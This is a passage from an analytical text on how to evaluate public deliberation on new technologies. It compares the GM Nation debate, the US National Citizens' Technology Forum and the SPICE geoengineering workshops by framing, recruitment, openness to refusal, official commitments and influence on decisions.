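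| Could participants reject the technology? | The question guide, and what the final report did with refusals | Every answer on offer lets the technology go ahead |
| Had a decision-maker promised to respond? | A signed commitment with a date | Nobody in particular owes a reply |
| What changed afterwards? | Decision papers from before and after | The decision would have been the same without the exercise |

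Three exercises had very different results. The British government sponsored GM Nation in June and July 2003, while it was deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. New Statesman (2003) put the cost at £500,000. About 20,000 people came to six national meetings and several hundred smaller ones, and the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires.

The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, on nanotechnology and human enhancement, had 74 participants. They met at six American universities for two weekends, joined nine two-hour online sessions in between, and wrote a consensus report at each site.

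SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British research project on cooling the planet with reflective particles. Its engineers wanted to pump plain water out of a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon. In 2011 the public research councils withheld funding for the trial until a panel had reviewed it against five criteria, one of which concerned the views of the public and interest groups.

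### Who set the question

GM Nation was open to different views of what it should cover. An advisory commission with members from different sides of the dispute had proposed the debate in 2001. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops, eight of them with people who had taken no part in the controversy, to learn which issues mattered to participants. But the debate's headline figures came from a form with 13 standard attitude questions, which left less room for those issues.

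In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) describe their work as the debate's official evaluators. They received the steering board's list of objectives only after the first workshop, and the board wrote the list partly because the evaluators had asked for one. Some objectives, such as running an "innovative" debate, were impossible to measure. Organisers who write their goals late can choose goals they have already met, so a reviewer should ask for a dated copy of the goals.

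The evaluators also joined late and had no detailed contract. The debate's budget did not cover an evaluation, so the sponsor did not pay them. This kept them independent but gave them little power to insist on access. The contractors kept them out of one workshop and let them observe only two of the ten small discussion groups. Anyone commissioning a review should appoint the reviewer before the first meeting and guarantee access in the contract.

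University researchers chose the topic of the American forum. Participants could decide which concerns to pursue, but they started from a briefing of about 60 pages that included fictional scenes, such as one in which a brain chip feeds information to its sleeping owner.

The SPICE funders had a narrower question, about one engineering test. In *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) explain how they widened it. They spent the first day of each workshop on climate change and four kinds of geoengineering, and introduced the SPICE trial on the second. They also avoided calling geoengineering an emergency measure or comparing it to natural processes.

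### Who came

Anyone could attend GM Nation's open meetings, but the people who did were not typical of the public. About two-thirds of those who filled in the evaluators' form at the national meetings had a degree, compared with a fifth of the population aged 16 to 74. Fifty-seven per cent disagreed that the people in the room were a fair cross-section of the public. Many complained that nearly everyone there opposed GM crops, so they had nobody to argue with.

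The organisers had foreseen this and, as a check, recruited 77 people from varied backgrounds to meet in small groups. The evaluators also put the organisers' attitude questions to a representative sample of the public, and found that debate participants were more negative about GM food than the general public. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) covered this finding in February. The next month, the Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, told the House of Commons that the debate had shown that 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial GM crops.

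Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, was more careful. She told Parliament that people new to the subject were more open-minded but still very cautious, and that their hostility seemed to deepen as they learned more (Hansard, 2004). Correcting for who turned up therefore weakens the opposition but does not turn it into support.

Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*, call their efforts to match the American population largely successful. That is fair for sex, age and race but not for politics or education. Nine per cent of the participants were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent of the country, and 31 per cent had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent. Participants also needed internet access, though the sites offered to arrange it at libraries.

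For SPICE, a recruitment agency approached people in public places in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham and invited them to discuss responses to climate change, without mentioning geoengineering. The 32 who came were a reasonable cross-section of those places. The group excluded campaigners by design, some of whom opposed the trial in an open letter to the government. It also left out everyone outside Britain, although reflective particles in the stratosphere would affect other countries too. Pidgeon and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

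### Whether people could say no

Participants in GM Nation could reject GM crops. More than half thought the crops should never be introduced, according to a BBC report reproduced by the campaign site GMWatch.

The American participants rejected some technologies as well, but this is easy to miss. By the end they opposed four of the five enhancements they were asked about, accepting only implants that catch disease early. The share who wanted to avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development rose from 39 to 53 per cent. Yet none of the twelve themes that Hamlett and colleagues drew from the six consensus reports is a limit on enhancement itself. The themes cover conditions such as regulation, fair access, safety and privacy, and five of the six sites recommended developing the technologies to maximise their benefits. A group that has to agree on every line tends to write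 down conditions, because opponents and supporters of a technology can both accept them. A reviewer should therefore read the individual questionnaires alongside the agreed text.

In the SPICE workshops, almost everyone was willing to let the balloon trial go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it. Very few were comfortable with the technology the trial was meant to support. One participant thought the engineers should find out whether the particles worked before designing a way to deliver them. A funder that asked only about the trial would have recorded public approval and missed the discomfort with the technology.

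### What officials had promised

Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, record the British government's pledge to take lay views into account along with expert advice. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the steering board, recalled in an Open University programme that the board had pressed Beckett to state clearly how the government would use the results. The pledge was so loose that ministers could hardly break it. At the national meetings, 80 per cent of respondents thought the debate had come too late to influence policy, and 72 per cent did not expect the government to take it seriously. A firmer pledge would have named the person who would reply, set a date and listed the decisions that were still open.

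The American forum had no such pledge. A year later, on 9 March 2009, Guston arranged a briefing for the nanotechnology caucus in Congress, where researchers handed out summaries of the recommendations. Some Colorado participants also wrote an open letter to their representatives. Neither group of politicians had asked for the advice or had a pending decision that it could inform.

SPICE had the strongest arrangement, because the trial could not proceed until the panel was satisfied. The panel's five members were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists, according to slides published by the National Academies. When the panel met in June 2011, it accepted the public workshops as sufficient but found other requirements unmet. It asked the team to consult interest groups, plan how to inform people living near the site, and keep the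 wider risks and ethics under review.

### Whether the deliberation caused the outcome

Officials can hold a debate and then make a decision that has no connection to it. To look for a connection, a reviewer can ask what the decision would have been if the participants' views had settled it, and compare that with the actual decision.

On 9 March 2004, Beckett announced that she opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape varieties tested in large field trials but approved the maize in principle, with conditions. She based this distinction on the trials, which had measured the effects on farmland wildlife. Participants in the public debate had shown little support for early commercial growing of any GM crop, so she would have refused the maize too if their views had settled the matter. Challenged on this in Parliament, she replied that nobody had intended the debate as a referendum. Rowe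 and colleagues judged the debate's influence to be minor.

Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, gave up its plans. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's explanation that the government's conditions were still undefined and the delay would make an ageing variety unprofitable. Judging by the result alone would therefore overstate the participants' influence. The debate may have helped a little, since Beckett said her rules on labelling and on separating GM from other crops met the public's wish for caution. But much of the detail came from her scientific and advisory committees, which would have given the same advice without the debate's 600 village-hall meetings.

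The SPICE team cancelled its trial in 2012, and the people involved gave several explanations:

- Pidgeon and colleagues blame mainly a dispute over a patent application for the hose, and Cressey, in *Canceled*, reported the same dispute at the time.
- Matthew Watson, the project leader, gave two reasons, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. One was the patent, which some colleagues feared could be used for commercial gain, and the other was the lack of international agreement on how to govern such research.
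- Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, told Physics World that the funder had been very slow and "we've had enough of waiting".
- A statement published by the Science Media Centre pointed out that the project had never cleared its review, which was reason enough to postpone the trial.
- A university submission, REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, credits the university's own framework for responsible innovation with the withdrawal. REF is the national assessment that helps decide how much public money British universities receive, so the university had a reason to claim the credit.

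The workshops' verdict cannot have stopped the trial, because almost all the participants would have allowed it. Some of them distrusted commercial involvement and wanted international rules, which matches Watson's two reasons, but the team discovered the patent problem itself, and experts had already called for international rules. The funder's power to withhold money probably mattered more, since it kept the balloon on the ground while the dispute came to light. Even that was partly luck, because The Conversation reports that the applicants had told the funders about the patent before the £1.6 million award, so it could have been dealt with at the start.

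The American forum had no policy outcome to explain.

### Options lost between the workshop and the policy

An exercise can have some influence even if most of what participants put forward is lost. In the climate planning that Muiderman and her colleagues studied, this often happened late in the process. Workshops produced a range of options by treating the future as uncertain and contested, but officials then dropped many of them when fitting the results into existing plans that assumed a fairly predictable future.

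A reviewer needs to list the options that appear in the scenarios, in the participants' own notes and in the final policy, and ask who removed each missing one and why. If she had only sat in on one of those workshops, she would have seen a wide range of options and approved.

By this test, the SPICE exercise lost one of its participants' demands, which is easy to miss because the panel's procedure was careful. Participants wanted governments to work on international rules while the research went on. The panel had no authority over governments, so it turned this demand into a request that the engineers keep a "living document" on risks and ethics. It could at least have passed the demand to a ministry and published the reply.

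### Whose future it was

Some critics think these repairs miss the main problem, which is power. Sponsors decide which futures are worth discussing, and after a well-run exercise their vision can look like everyone's. Konrad and Böhle argue in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes* that groups differ greatly in their ability to shape or question such visions. They describe a study at a Swedish trade show for elderly care technology, where companies, public bodies and researchers largely agreed that future old people would use more and more technology. Old people, their relatives and many of the professions that look after them were missing from the discussion.

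Another study, from Finland, found that officials kept promoting "personalised medicine" between 2005 and 2015, but the promise shifted from better care for citizens towards economic growth. Someone who approved of it in 2005 and still did in 2015 would have been approving of something different.

The word "we" can hide such differences. Böhnert's *Whose future?* examines writing on long-term policy that uses "we" as though everyone knew the same things, could cope equally well and had the same to lose. For most Native Americans, he notes, the collapse that others fear in the future has already happened. A reviewer can test a report by replacing each "we" with a named group. In the triage case, "we will all get an answer sooner" might be true for a confident caller in a hurry but not for Ruth's mother.

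MacFarlane (2018), in *Managing the Future Imaginary*, compares the social scientists who run these exercises to public relations staff, and argues that people who have discussed an extreme scenario may more readily accept a milder version when it reaches the market. The American forum offers some evidence against this. After participants read about brain chips and discussed them for a month, their support for public spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale. Visitors to the museum forums on gene editing also became less willing to accept enhancement. But 98 per cent of the American forum's participants were still hopeful about the technologies at the end, and the forum did not test how people would react to real products years later, which is the subject of MacFarlane's claim.

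He also points out that many of these researchers work on short contracts and depend on their clients. The reviewer may be in the same position, so a review should state who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication.

### Learning and capacity as results

Practitioners reply that some benefits lie outside policy. If anticipatory governance is a capacity spread through society, an exercise that leaves people better able to discuss a technology has achieved something, even if it did not influence policy.

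Participants in the American forum answered six factual questions before and after it, and the average number of correct answers rose from 4 to 5.3. A second score, which ran from −6 to 12 and gave more credit for right answers that people were sure of, rose from 3.7 to 9. The share with no opinion on whether the risks outweighed the benefits fell from 55 to 3 per cent. Participants also felt more competent to discuss such subjects.

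However, participants became less confident that their opinions could affect politics. The summary of Hamlett and colleagues' report mentions only "increased feelings of efficacy", and the drop in confidence appears nine pages in. The participants may have been realistic, since no official had agreed to act on their advice.

Learning is a weak defence of an exercise if organisers cite it only after its recommendations have failed, because almost any meeting teaches somebody something. Organisers should say in advance who is supposed to learn what, and avoid implying that a decision depends on the participants. They also need a comparison group, for example by recruiting 150 people, choosing half at random to attend, and testing everyone before the exercise, just after it and six months later. The test should include questions about the weaknesses of the arguments people favour, or people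 may score well just by repeating the briefing.

Different evidence shows whether an institution has gained capacity. A reviewer can check whether a ministry now has a budget and named staff for this work, and whether any law or rule obliges it to reply. If the triage ministry took six months to arrange its first patient workshops and could arrange the next in six weeks, it has gained something useful, unless everyone who knew how to do it left when the grant ended.

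Change is harder to establish inside laboratories. Guston reported that scientists who hosted doctoral students changed some of their practices. But the main source of evidence was the researchers who promoted the method, and a scientist may give a polite answer to someone who has shared his laboratory for months. In an annual report, the Arizona centre CNS-ASU listed "the deepening integration" of nanoscience researchers into its work as a major achievement. That shows scientists were willing to take part, but not that they did their research differently.

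Laboratory records would be better evidence than interviews. A reviewer could compare a laboratory's protocols, safety procedures, orders for materials and grant applications from before a social scientist's visit with those from a year after it. The reviewer could also make the same comparison for similar laboratories that had no visitor, because laboratories often change their methods for other reasons, such as a student leaving or a new grant arriving. If four out of ten laboratories changed a safety procedure after a visit, and three out of ten did so without one, the visits would account for about one change, and even that could be chance with so few laboratories.
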